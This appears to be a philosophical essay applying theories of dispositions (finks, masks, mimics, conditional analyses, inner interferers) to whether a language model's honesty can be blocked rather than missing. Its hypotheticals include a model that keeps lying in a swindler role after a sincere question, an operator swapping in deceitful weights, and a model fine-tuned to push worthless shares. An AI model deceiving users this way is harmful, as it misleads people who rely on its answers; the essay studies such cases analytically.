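# Whether learned AI values are standing dispositions that can be blocked, and how a blocked value differs from a missing one

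## What is the difference between having a value and acting on it now?

A standing disposition is a lasting readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and it exists even while nothing shows it. For example, an honest woman tells nobody the truth while she is asleep, but her friends do not think she has stopped being honest. They would say much the same if she were distracted or exhausted, though if she lied to them for a month, say, they would start to doubt her honesty. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to have such a disposition and what can stop it from showing.

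The same questions arise about language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to give weight to honesty, among other things. Suppose a model has been answering questions truthfully, and a user then tells it to play a swindler in a story. It says, in character, that a worthless share will double by Friday.

An honest person who is asleep hasn't failed to be honest, because nobody has asked her a question. A model that plays a swindler at a user's request probably hasn't failed either, because the user knows what he asked for. But suppose the user steps out of the story and sincerely asks whether he should buy the share, and the model keeps answering as the swindler. The situation now calls for honesty, and the model isn't being honest. Perhaps it never had the value, or perhaps it has the value and something kept it from working. These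 diagnoses call for different repairs and support different predictions about what the model will do later.

### Active states and standing ones

An occurrent state is a mental state that is active now, such as a current thought or a felt desire. Alvin Goldman drew the contrast for desire in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). On his account, an occurrent want is something going on in consciousness, as when a woman at her desk feels the wish to be in Italy. A standing want is a disposition to have occurrent wants of that kind, and it may last for years, even while she is asleep or thinking about something else. Goldman held that a standing want affects action only by becoming active. It can therefore fail to produce an act either because it never becomes active or because it becomes active but still doesn't lead to the act.

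Most later discussion concerns belief and not desire, but the structure is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind, and dispositionally the rest of the time. In a lecture in the Gifford Archives, the speaker argues that we should accept that standing beliefs exist. He has believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, but he has not been continuously assenting to it. If believing were only an occurrence, he would lose that belief whenever his mind wandered, and he would lose most of his other beliefs whenever he fell asleep.

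The standard example of a disposition outside the mind is a glass that would break if struck. Being struck is the *stimulus* and breaking is the *manifestation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for its having the dispositions it has, so a fragile glass can sit in a cupboard for a century without cracking. But anyone who attributes a disposition still has to name the conditions under which it would manifest. In the encyclopedia's entry on belief, the statement that Corina runs a six-minute mile can be true while she sleeps, but only if there are conditions under which she would actually run one. Similarly, the claim that a model is honest deep down is empty if the person making it can't name any conditions under which the model would answer honestly.

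What makes a state occurrent is less settled than the wide use of the word suggests. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, rejects two common answers. One is that occurrent states are the conscious ones. The other is that non-occurrent states are dispositions, with occurrent states as their manifestations. Goldman's account relies on both. Bartlett proposes instead that occurrent states are simply active states. For language models his proposal is the more useful one, since nobody can at present establish whether a model is conscious of anything, whereas researchers can at least investigate whether some stored piece of information is at work in a particular computation. "Occurrent" can therefore mean active, and leave consciousness open. (One can accept this and still treat values as standing dispositions. Bartlett's objection is to the idea that the contrast between dispositions and their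 manifestations explains what occurrency *is*.)

An active state can also occur without the matching standing one. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely affirm that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as though they believed otherwise. He says their occurrent judgment diverges from their dispositional belief, and he places them "in-between" having the belief and lacking it. A single sincere statement from a person, or a single honest answer from a model, is therefore weak evidence of a standing belief or value.

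### Aristotle's learner, knower and thinker

Aristotle drew much the same distinction in the fourth century BC, and added another. In *De Anima* II.5 (translated by J. A. Smith, on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), he separates three senses in which a man may be "a knower". Any man is a knower in the sense that human beings can learn. A man who has learned grammar is a knower even while he is thinking about something else. A man who is now recognising a particular letter as an A is a knower in the most proper sense.

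The same distinctions apply to honesty as to grammar. Someone who could learn to care about the truth, but hasn't, is missing the value. An honest person who is asleep has it as a standing disposition, and a witness who is correcting her own testimony is acting on it. Aristotle complained that ordinary talk about "potential" doesn't distinguish the first two cases. We might say that a boy could become a general and say the same of a grown man, though the man is much closer to the job.

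The steps between these conditions also differ in kind. The learner gains knowledge by being changed through repeated instruction. The grammarian only starts to use knowledge he already has, and Aristotle thinks calling this an alteration is as absurd as saying that building a house alters the builder. When a model starts giving honest answers where it gave none before, an observer would want to know whether it has just acquired the value of honesty or begun to act on a value it already had.

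Then there is the condition that Aristotle attaches to the knower. The man who has grammar can exercise it at will "in the absence of any external counteracting cause". Aristotle, in *Second Part of the Physics*, Book VIII, chapter 4, states the condition again and gives a reason for it: the knower exercises his knowledge if nothing prevents him, since otherwise he would be in the contradictory state of not knowing. This puts a burden on anyone who claims that a value is present and silent. If the occasion has come and the value does not show, there has to be something that prevents it, and whoever makes the claim should be able to say what. (The word "external" appears in *De Anima* and not in the *Physics* passage. For models that small difference will turn out to matter a good deal, because many of the candidate obstacles sit inside the model.)

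The *Physics* chapter also discusses removing obstacles, using the example of an inflated wineskin held under water by a stone. When someone takes the stone away, the skin shoots up. Aristotle calls that person only the accidental cause of the motion, because the skin already had the tendency to rise. Similarly, a slight intervention that makes a model honest again may only have removed an obstacle to a tendency the model already had. But the small size of the intervention does not prove this, since a small intervention can also create a new tendency. Telling the two cases apart takes further evidence.

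In *De Anima* II.1, Aristotle compares waking to contemplating, and sleeping to having knowledge without using it. In II.5, he notes that we say a sleeping person "sees", meaning that she has the power of sight. He adds that a person can use knowledge, such as knowledge of grammar, whenever he wishes, but can see only when a visible object is present. Any values a language model has are more like sight in this respect, because the model computes nothing until it receives text.

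### Believing already, and being ready to believe

Aristotle's distinction between someone who can learn grammar and someone who already knows it seems clear partly because grammar takes years to learn. The distinction is harder to draw when something can be acquired in a second. The philosopher Robert Audi discussed such cases in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. Nearly everyone would agree at once, though hardly anyone had considered it before. Did they already believe it, or did they form the belief only when asked?

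It seems natural to say that someone who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Defenders of this view call these further beliefs implicit, because the person could quickly derive them from what she explicitly believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speed comes in degrees, so this view draws no sharp line between what a person believes implicitly and what merely follows from her beliefs.

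Audi distinguishes a *dispositional belief* from a *disposition to believe*. A dispositional belief is one that the person has already formed but is not using at the moment. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief when the matter comes up. This readiness is still more than a bare capacity to believe, which people have for almost any proposition given enough evidence and time. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Belief Structure Grounds and Intellectual Virtue*, a review of a later book in which Audi discusses the distinction again, reports his view that someone disposed to believe a proposition already has a causal basis for the belief and need only think of the proposition. The reviewer finds the point valuable but thinks the distinction needs more work, which seems fair.

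Audi's view has the advantage of economy, since it does not attribute infinitely many beliefs about planets to each person. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, a thesis on the metaphysics of belief, likewise argues that philosophers have misapplied the contrast between occurrent and dispositional belief and so attribute too many beliefs to people. The difficulty is that asking people whether they believe something does not reveal whether they believed it already or were only ready to believe it, because they say yes in either case.

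A belief someone already holds can affect what she does before anyone asks about it, while a belief she would form only when asked cannot. Suppose two drivers have each read, in different parts of the morning paper, everything needed to conclude that the bridge is closed. One has drawn the conclusion and takes another road. The other has not put the pieces together and drives up to the barrier, although she would have said "of course it's closed" if anyone had raised it at breakfast.

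A model does not have a value just because it would quickly acquire that value if someone trained it or asked it to. Similarly, a man who would come to care about farm animals after one afternoon in a slaughterhouse does not care about them yet, and what he buys reflects that. Developers can train a capable model, often quickly, to behave in a great many ways, including cruelly. If a model had every value it could easily acquire, it would count as both honest and deceitful.

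### Where a model could keep a value

To apply this to a language model, we need to know which parts of it last and which are temporary. A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how the function turns input into output, and larger models have billions of them. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. Whatever a model carries from one conversation to the next is in its weights, apart from notes that some products save in a separate memory.

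*Pretraining* is the first large stage of training. The developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. This teaches it grammar, facts, and how both honest people and liars write. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a helpful assistant, and anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the assistant again for other purposes.

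The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any instructions from the company that runs the service. A prompt changes what the model does without changing its weights. The order to play a swindler is part of a prompt.

While the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called its *internal activity*, which differ from one prompt to the next. The weights correspond to standing states and the internal activity to occurrent ones, but only roughly, because an instruction early in a conversation can shape every later answer without changing the weights.

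Researchers commonly examine a model's internal activity in two ways. One is to train a *probe*, a simple predictor that reads a piece of information from the activity, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The other is *steering*, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in the activity (roughly, a fixed pattern of numbers) while the model runs. Steering tests whether the direction influences behaviour, but a strong enough change may produce behaviour that the model would never have reached otherwise.

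A *persona* is the character, with its traits, that a model produces in a conversation. The same weights produce both the polite assistant and the swindler, so the question "Is it honest?" can have one answer for the character and a different one for the model.

A model's *value* is a learned tendency to weigh a consideration, such as honesty, across many situations. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious or feel anything. A blog survey, *The Dispositional-Occurrent Distinction* (2015), describes a contrast between single-track dispositions, which have one kind of trigger and one kind of manifestation, and multi-track dispositions, which have several of each. Honesty is multi-track because a model can show it by answering truthfully, admitting ignorance, or correcting a false impression that nobody has complained about. A model that only ever declines to invent dates has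 a much narrower disposition than honesty.

Under the definition, a value manifests when the consideration counts for something in what the model does, even if other considerations outweigh it. A manifestation can also be private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. Many philosophers who explain belief by dispositions now count private responses, such as his silent disapproval, among the things that show the belief. The nearest counterpart in a model is its internal activity. Researchers can inspect that activity, but it is harder to say whether anything they find there should count as a manifestation of a value.

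Whether a value must correspond to an identifiable item inside the model is also an open question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a parallel dispute about belief. Representationalists think a belief is a stored item that helps cause behaviour. Their opponents compare beliefs to personality traits, because no single inner state makes a person extraverted and perhaps none makes her believe that it will rain. If values are like that, a probe's failure to find a representation of honesty would not show that the model lacks that value.

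Prompts make Audi's distinction hard to apply. Suppose a pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, answers truthfully whenever the prompt opens with a description of a scrupulous librarian. The description might trigger honesty that was already in the weights. Or it might supply the honesty, while the weights supply only the skill to follow the description. If the same model follows a description of a liar just as readily, the second account looks better. On that account, the weights hold a readiness to adopt a value for the length of a conversation. The first account would gain support if the model were consistently honest in tasks where no prompt had mentioned honesty.

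### Three explanations of a failure

When the user in the earlier example sincerely asks about the share and gets the swindler's answer, three things may be true of the model.

- The value is *missing*. Training never instilled honesty, or instilled it for questions of fact and never for questions put to a character, or did instil it and later training destroyed it.
- The value is *blocked*. The model has it, for this kind of case too, but something prevents it from affecting the answer. Philosophers speak here of masks, which stop a disposition from showing and leave it in place, and of finks, which can remove it at the moment of the test.
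- The value is *outweighed*. Honesty did count in the choice, and it lost to something stronger, perhaps the instruction to stay in character. (The human relative of this case, acting against one's own better judgment, is what Aristotle discussed as weakness of will.)

The user reads the same false sentence in each case, but the cases differ in what would have changed it. If honesty was outweighed, a stronger reason to be honest, such as a risk to the user's life savings, should at some point change the answer. If honesty was blocked, a stronger reason may have no effect, but removing the obstacle should restore it without new teaching. If honesty was missing, there is nothing to strengthen or unblock, so the developer has to begin with instruction, as Aristotle's learner does.

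## What does it mean for a disposition to be blocked and not lost?

One influential account of dispositions leaves no room for blocked values. It is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed in the middle of the twentieth century:

*An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C.*

Here C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. A glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The analysis is appealing because it replaces a property that nobody can see with a claim about what would happen.

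For honesty, let C be someone sincerely asking the model a question it can answer, and let M be the model answering truthfully. This covers only part of honesty, but it is enough for the example. When the user sincerely asks the swindler about the share, C occurs and M doesn't. So on the simple analysis, the model was not disposed to answer honestly in that situation, and it makes no sense to ask whether it had the disposition all along. If the analysis is right, a blocked disposition is no different from a missing one.

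### Finks

C. B. Martin thought of a counterexample to the simple analysis in 1957, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his version was not published until 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a dead wire is attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple analysis counts it as live, even though it is dead until a conductor approaches. The matching case for honesty is a deceitful model inside a system that detects sincere questions and loads honest weights before the model replies.

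The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would not conduct if touched, so the simple analysis is wrong again, because it counts the live wire as dead. George Molnar pointed out that fuses already work this way. The matching AI case is an honest model whose operator has set the system to load deceitful weights as soon as a user asks a sincere question about the operator's products.

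David Lewis (1997) argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that the device can work even if it reacts only after the conductor touches the wire, because many manifestations take time. Suppose the manifestation is a current strong enough, and long enough, to electrocute somebody. The wire may conduct for a moment, but a circuit breaker can cut off the current before it electrocutes anyone, so the conditional is still false. A model also produces its answer piece by piece, so a system could in principle swap the weights after the opening phrase.

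A finked disposition differs from one that was lost beforehand. Lewis mentions glassblowers, who anneal a new joint (heat it and let it cool slowly) to make it less fragile. The annealed joint has lost some of its fragility whether or not anyone strikes it, whereas a glass with finkish fragility is as fragile as any other until someone strikes it. So if fine-tuning removed a model's honesty in March, a lie in April is due to a missing value, not a fink.

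### Masks

Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) give another kind of counterexample, the packed glass. A fragile glass packed carefully in a box won't break if someone strikes it, so the simple analysis implies that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. But people pack glasses because they think the glasses are disposed to break, and nobody thinks the packing makes the glass itself tougher.

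Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, argues that a disposition normally needs both its causal basis and suitable surroundings to manifest. The causal basis is the properties of the object that produce the manifestation, such as the microstructure of the glass. A fink removes this basis, while a mask, which Bird calls an antidote, leaves it intact and interferes with the surroundings. For example, an antidote that works by changing the victim's body leaves the poison unchanged. Honesty is masked in the same way when a model's weights still dispose it to answer truthfully, but an order in its prompt to stay in character keeps this disposition from showing in the answer.

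It can be hard to tell a mask from a fink. Bird imagines a short-tempered man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a calming drug as soon as he feels provoked, the drug is a fink, because it changes the brain state that made him short-tempered. If he bites his tongue instead, that looks more like a mask, because he is still short-tempered and only stops himself from showing it.

In one respect language models are easier to classify. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so if the causal basis of a model's honesty lies in its weights, an order to play a swindler can't be a fink. It can at most be a mask. (The answer is less clear if the basis lies partly in the internal activity, which the order does change. Whether something inside the model could do the blocking is a further question.)

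Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that an observer who can't tell a lost disposition from one that is temporarily blocked can't predict what the object will do next time. He also argues that a mask need not work every time. Bubble wrap might mean that a glass breaks in 20% of drops instead of 50%, or that it chips instead of shattering. Similarly, an order to play a role might make a model lie more often without making it lie every time, or it might turn a plain warning about the share into a vague one.

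### Mimics

A mimic makes an object behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In an example Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, so under the simple analysis it is disposed to break, even though it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model with no regard for the truth would seem honest if a separate fact-checking program corrected its false answers before anyone read them.

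Lewis thinks that to call something fragile is to say it would break in the direct way that fragile things usually do, so breaking because the Hater intervenes doesn't count. He doesn't think every dispositional word works this way. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences so that other infections can kill. "Honest" seems closer to "fragile". We wouldn't call a man honest because his wife intercepts his letters and corrects the lies. A hospital that only needs correct answers might not care whether they come from the model or the checker, but without the checker it could get wrong ones.

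### A repair that handles finks but not masks

Lewis accepted Martin's refutation but thought that a more careful conditional could survive it. His reformed analysis, slightly simplified, is this:

*An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to M.*

An intrinsic property is one that an object has regardless of what is around it. B is the causal basis. The live wire with the fuse has such a property, perhaps its free electrons. The wire would lose its power to conduct when touched, but it would conduct if it were touched and kept B, so the analysis correctly classifies it as live.

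The short version of Lewis's analysis leaves out a clause needed to handle the dead wire. Suppose an object has half of the basis for a disposition, and a fink would supply the other half on contact. The half it has would be among the causes of M, so without this clause the object would wrongly count as already having the disposition. Lewis therefore requires B to be everything the object itself contributes to causing M. The dead wire has no such property until the device acts.

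None of this solves the problem of the packed glass. The glass would keep its microstructure when struck anyway, so supposing that it does changes nothing, and the packing still absorbs the blow. In the swindler case, nothing was going to change the model's weights either. If they stay fixed while the user asks about the share, the model gives the same false answer. The reformed analysis therefore still implies that a model under this order isn't disposed to answer honestly.

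Mimics are also a problem for Lewis's analysis. The struck dish keeps the microstructure that gives it its distinctive sound, and that sound brings the Hater, so the blow and the microstructure together cause the breaking. Busck Gundersen (2017) assessed a range of strategies for defending the analysis against masks and mimics, and concluded that some fail and the others threaten to make Lewis's amendments redundant.

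### A value with exceptions

Lewis responded to masks by specifying the stimulus more carefully. He would define a poison as something disposed to kill "if ingested without its antidote", not just if ingested. Someone who takes the antidote hasn't met that condition, so his survival is no counterexample. Lewis suspected that the choice between speaking of a masked disposition and specifying the stimulus more fully was only a matter of "book-keeping".

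In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) reject this kind of move, which they call "getting specific". Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen take it further than Lewis did and use it to defend the simple analysis itself. On their view, the packed glass lacks the disposition to break when struck but has the disposition to break when struck without packing. It would break under those conditions, so the simple analysis gives the right answer. The same treatment works for finks. Choi adds that Lewis needed this kind of move to defend his own analysis, and that once it is allowed, Martin's wires give no reason to abandon the simple one.

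This yields a rival description of the model that plays a swindler, in which the model has had a value of honesty-except-in-role since training. When the user asks the swindler about the share, the exception applies, so the model's value is not blocked.

Some human cases are plainly better described as an exception to a disposition than as a blocked disposition. A woman may bluff at poker and be scrupulous everywhere else. The game doesn't block her honesty, because her honesty never covered bluffing, and she would say so. It is harder to be sure whether the model's value has an exception or is blocked, and its developer needs to know because only an exception would call for new teaching.

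One objection to the rival description is that it would have to list endlessly many interferers, since packing, bubble wrap, a soft carpet, a watchful sorcerer and countless other things can save a glass from breaking. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* raises this objection against both defenders. Choi has to exclude every possible interferer from the stimulus, but any list of them will either be incomplete or rely on the idea of fragility it was meant to explain. Gundersen appeals to standard conditions instead but doesn't specify what they are.

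Someone might describe a model as "honest except when playing a role", then have to add an exception for very long conversations and another for questions in verse. If they eventually replace the list with "honest except when something interferes", they are again describing a blocked value.

Bird's objection is about explanation. Suppose a man has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, and a cobra then bites him. Dimercaprol does nothing against cobra venom, and he dies. The venom's plain disposition to kill explains his death, but a disposition to kill people who have taken no antidote to any poison does not, because he had taken one.

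Suppose the swindler lies about the share but, still in character, correctly warns the user not to drink alcohol with his medicine. A disposition to be honest except when playing a role can't explain the warning, because the model was playing a role when it gave it. A general honesty that the role masks only on some subjects could explain it, but so could a concern for the user's health, so the case isn't decisive. A defender of the first explanation could narrow the exception to questions about money, and this may be right, but every such repair makes the list of qualifications longer.

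### Duplicates and Achilles' heels

Lewis gave another argument against the simple analysis. A sorcerer likes a fragile glass and watches it without changing it, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the instant anyone strikes it. A second, unprotected glass is exactly like it inside, and is surely disposed to break when struck. If exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, then the sorcerer's glass is disposed to break when struck too.

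Lewis illustrates the principle with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very big brother. Messing with Willie is dangerous because of his brother's disposition, not his own. By the same reasoning, the disposition to give true answers in the earlier example belongs to the fact-checking program, not the model.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this principle counts against Lewis's own treatment of masks. The packed glass has an unpacked duplicate that is disposed to break when struck, so the packed glass must also be disposed to break when struck, and not only when struck without packing. Choi's earlier paper *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) accepted that Bird's cases succeed if dispositions are intrinsic. Choi's *The Conditional Analysis of Dispositions and the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis* (2009) later argued that the intrinsic nature of dispositions, properly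 understood, threatens neither the simple nor the reformed analysis.

Language models have actual duplicates, because a company can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once. One copy may play a swindler while another helps with homework. If values belong to the weights, both copies have the same values, so the order to play a swindler can't have removed honesty from the first. But this doesn't rule out that both copies only ever had a narrower value, honesty except when playing a role. The parallel claim about glasses is hard to accept, because it would mean that no glass, packed or not, is disposed to break when struck. For models it is a real possibility, because training might have taught the exception along with the value.

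Manley and Wasserman object that defining a disposition by specific conditions gives wrong results, even when those conditions are very precise. Vetter sets out their examples in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* Suppose "fragile" means disposed to break when dropped from exactly one metre, through air of a certain density, onto a surface of a certain hardness. A sturdy concrete block might survive almost anything but have one weak spot, its Achilles' heel. If it lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the conditions in the definition happened to be those conditions, the block would wrongly count as fragile.

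A crystal glass that breaks in nearly every kind of fall is still fragile if it survives one peculiar kind, even if someone defines fragility by that kind of fall. Likewise, a model that habitually lies isn't honest just because it tells the truth in response to one exact wording. Nor does lying only in response to one odd string of characters show that a model lacks the value of honesty.

### Counting cases

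Manley and Wasserman conclude that a disposition goes with *many* precise conditionals and not with any single one. On their account:

*An object is disposed to M when C if and only if, in a suitable proportion of C-cases, it would M.*

A C-case is one fully specific way for the stimulus to occur, such as a drop from a certain height onto a certain floor. The fragile glass breaks in a suitable proportion of its C-cases, even though packing or a sorcerer protects it in some of them, while the concrete block breaks in hardly any. The account also explains degrees of fragility, since one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases. A single conditional can't capture these degrees because it is either true or false.

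Vetter asks what the proportion has to be suitable *for*. In her illustration, a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it. But Manley and Wasserman also count a man named Fred as disposed to become violent in the evening if he would do so on about a third of evenings. Their account doesn't explain why a third is enough for Fred. We can also set the threshold for honesty at different levels, since a record that is good enough in a drinking companion might get an accountant dismissed.

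Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 varied, sincere questions and gets honest answers to 970. By most standards, 97% is a suitable proportion, so the model counts as disposed to answer honestly. It answers the other 30 falsely, and we have not yet specified which questions those are.

In one version, the failures are scattered across different topics and different points in a conversation, and the evaluator can find nothing that sets them apart from the 970. Most services choose each piece of a model's answer partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The simplest explanation is that the model has about a 3% chance of failing on any question. In that case, if the evaluator asked all 1,000 questions again, she should expect about 30 failures, but only about one on a question the model had failed before.

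The model may have failed those 30 questions without anything masking its honesty. Turyn notes that when a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. But scattered failures can still have particular causes. If the model failed the *same* 30 questions every time, chance would no longer be a good explanation, and each question might be an Achilles' heel for its honesty.

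Suppose instead that 30 of the 1,000 questions followed an instruction to play a role, and that the model answered all 30 falsely and the other 970 honestly. If the chance of failure were 3% on every question, the chance of failing all 30 role-play questions would be 0.03^30, or about 2 in 10^46. The evaluator should therefore investigate how the role affects the model's answers instead of treating the model as slightly unreliable.

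She has to be careful about how she finds the feature, because any 30 conversations have something in common if one looks long enough. Ideally she would name the feature first and then test it on new questions. She also has to count the honest answers. If the model was playing the role for 300 of the questions and answered 270 of them honestly, the role has lowered the rate of honest answers from 100% to 90%, and it is at most a partial mask of the kind Turyn describes.

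The two versions also lead to different predictions. If the failures are scattered, the model should score about 97% on almost any new mixture of questions. If they all occur when the model is playing a role, the score depends on the mixture, and a test with 500 role-playing questions would lower it to 50% even though the model had not changed. An old complaint about the graded account is that it is hard to say how to weigh the possible cases against each other. Here that becomes a practical problem, because the 97% figure partly reflects how many role-playing questions the evaluator happened to include.

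The graded account alone doesn't distinguish the versions. It was meant to determine whether an object has a disposition, and as Turyn points out, it doesn't separate masked failures from chance ones. It also allows more than one description of the failures that share a feature. If C is any sincere question, the model is disposed to answer honestly, and the role looks like a mask. But if C is a sincere question put to a character, the model was honest in none of 30 cases, and one could equally say that its honesty has an exception or that training never instilled it for such cases.

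Asking the same 30 questions without the role wouldn't show which description is right, because they all predict honest answers in that case. They differ on what happens while the model is playing the role. If the role is a mask, it interferes with a process that would otherwise have led to an honest answer, just as packing absorbs a blow that would have cracked a glass. If the value has an exception for the role, that process doesn't start.

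## Can the thing that blocks a value be part of the model itself?

Packing is separate from the glass it protects, so it is easy to say that the glass stays fragile and the packing hides the fragility. In a model, the obstacle and the value are seldom so clearly separate. Suppose a brokerage fine-tunes an honest model until it recommends the brokerage's worthless shares to everyone who asks. Whatever now stops the honest answer is in the weights, and so is whatever remains of the honesty. If any honesty remains, the obstacle is an *intrinsic interferer*, a mask or fink that is part of the object that has the disposition.

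Philosophers disagree about whether something that blocks a disposition can be part of the thing that has it. If it can't, the brokerage's model has lost its honesty about the share, and no experiment is needed to establish that. If it can, the model may still have the value, and it makes sense to look for what remains of it and what is blocking it.

### The case against inner obstacles

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi imagines a triangle with a built-in property that turns it into a rectangle as soon as someone starts to count its corners. The count would come to four, but the object is plainly a triangle until the counting starts. However, Choi denies that a glass is fragile if it has a built-in property that destroys its brittle microstructure whenever something strikes it. On his view, an inner fink can coexist with the shape it would change, but not with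 a disposition it would remove.

Choi can still call a packed glass fragile because he takes "fragile" to describe how a thing would behave in ordinary surroundings, which contain no packing. But moving the glass to ordinary surroundings wouldn't remove an obstacle built into the glass itself.

Handfield and Bird give an everyday case in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Joon is lactose intolerant, but he can drink milk if he first mixes in lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. He is still intolerant, and the lactase is an antidote that masks his intolerance. Jim's body makes its own lactase. If an antidote inside the body could also mask a disposition, Jim would be lactose intolerant too, with his intolerance masked all his life. Handfield and Bird think he obviously isn't intolerant.

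Handfield's explanation, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, is that calling a glass fragile means its whole inner state would make it break if something struck it in ideal conditions. An inner "fink" is part of that state, so adding one gives the glass a different state that doesn't lead to breaking. The glass then has no fragility for the fink to interfere with.

*Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* criticizes C. B. Martin and John Heil's theory that a person follows the rule for addition because she is disposed to give correct sums, and that finks and masks explain her mistakes. Suppose Saul has silence, paper and plenty of coffee, but still answers 456 when asked for 189 plus 277 because he forgot to carry. Nothing outside Saul caused the mistake. If the cause is a lasting weakness of his memory, Handfield and Bird conclude that he lacks the plain disposition to add correctly. A model that lies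 in an ordinary conversation, with nothing odd in its prompt, is in much the same position.

### The case for them

Randolph Clarke's best-known example comes from his childhood. In a game of American football, he broke free of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball on the way. Clarke says he was disposed to carry the ball all the way if he tried, and also disposed to drop it while running. Both dispositions were his own, and the second masked the first.

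Choi has replied that the boy had only one relevant disposition, a probabilistic one, and scored on some runs and not others. Turyn accepts this for the football case but not for drunkenness, which is a state of the drinker's own body and seems to interfere with capacities he still has. Handfield and Bird can accept the case of the drunk because they are willing to grant, following Michael Fara, that an inner mask is possible if it is temporary. Fara's example is someone who gets a stomach-ache from lemons but has just drunk a glass of milk. He keeps the disposition while the milk protects him, but he would lose it if an operation on his gut protected him permanently.

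Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, defends the more general view that someone can have conflicting dispositions. A woman can want coffee for its taste and also want to refrain so that she can sleep, and Ashwell thinks having both desires involves being disposed both to drink it and to refrain. In later work she argues that anyone who accepts masks and finks, and who thinks typical dispositions are intrinsic, should accept inner masks and finks too.

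Choi's side runs into difficulty when something outside an object disables the obstacle inside it. For example, a sorcerer might stand next to the glass with the built-in protection, ready to suspend that protection the moment anyone strikes the glass. The glass would now shatter when struck, like any other glass. If the sorcerer's arrival has made it fragile, then its fragility depends on who is standing nearby, and so isn't intrinsic. If it still isn't fragile, then a glass can have a brittle microstructure and shatter in the usual way whenever it is struck, without being fragile. The remaining option is that it was fragile all along, which means accepting an inner fink.

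Choi's side could answer that the sorcerer works like Martin's electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live at the moment of contact. But the electro-fink gives the wire a power it lacked, whereas the sorcerer only stops something from happening.

Similar cases arise with language models. Suppose a customer happens to find a phrasing that gets the brokerage's model to answer honestly about the share. Someone who denies that a model can contain obstacles to its own values would say the honesty came from the phrasing. Someone who accepts such obstacles could say the phrasing removed one, but would need more evidence than this one answer.

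### Rusting aluminium and falling birds

Choi's main objection is that Clarke's reasoning counts too many things as inner masks. Clarke had also described a strong man who would lose his strength whenever he touched a heavy object. Clarke's reason for calling him strong is that he has the muscles that make people strong. But aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, and it doesn't rust only because a dense protective layer of oxide forms when it first meets oxygen and moisture. By Clarke's reasoning, aluminium is disposed to rust and the oxide layer masks that disposition. The same reasoning implies that a healthy bird is disposed to fall because it has weight, and that its ability to fly masks this disposition.

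The same reasoning gives odd results for models. Pretraining teaches a model everything it needs to write blackmail letters. If any inner property that prevents a response counts as a mask, every courteous assistant is a blackmailer whose disposition its later training masks. (Some readers will find this less absurd than the bird.)

Clarke replied that some inner properties mask a disposition and others remove it. Choi asked for a principle that separates the two, and Kittle (2015) tries to supply one in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. He first says that fully specifying a disposition requires stating the circumstances. A metallurgist who tests metal rods at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero may find that one is disposed to break when dropped. At home she would say that the same rod is not, and she would be right both times because she is talking about two dispositions. Likewise,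 a bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, and probably also at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. Calling it disposed to fall sounds absurd only if we mean in the circumstances in which it flies.

His second step is about how often a disposition has to show itself. An irascible man may lose his temper only half the times someone provokes him. If a bird has to fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall in those circumstances only if falling in 10% of them is enough. The threshold is lower for a young footballer. Perhaps carrying the ball all the way on 30% of runs is enough to count as disposed to carry it, and dropping it on 20% is enough to count as disposed to drop it, so a boy can easily have both dispositions. When running makes him drop the ball, one disposition masks the other.

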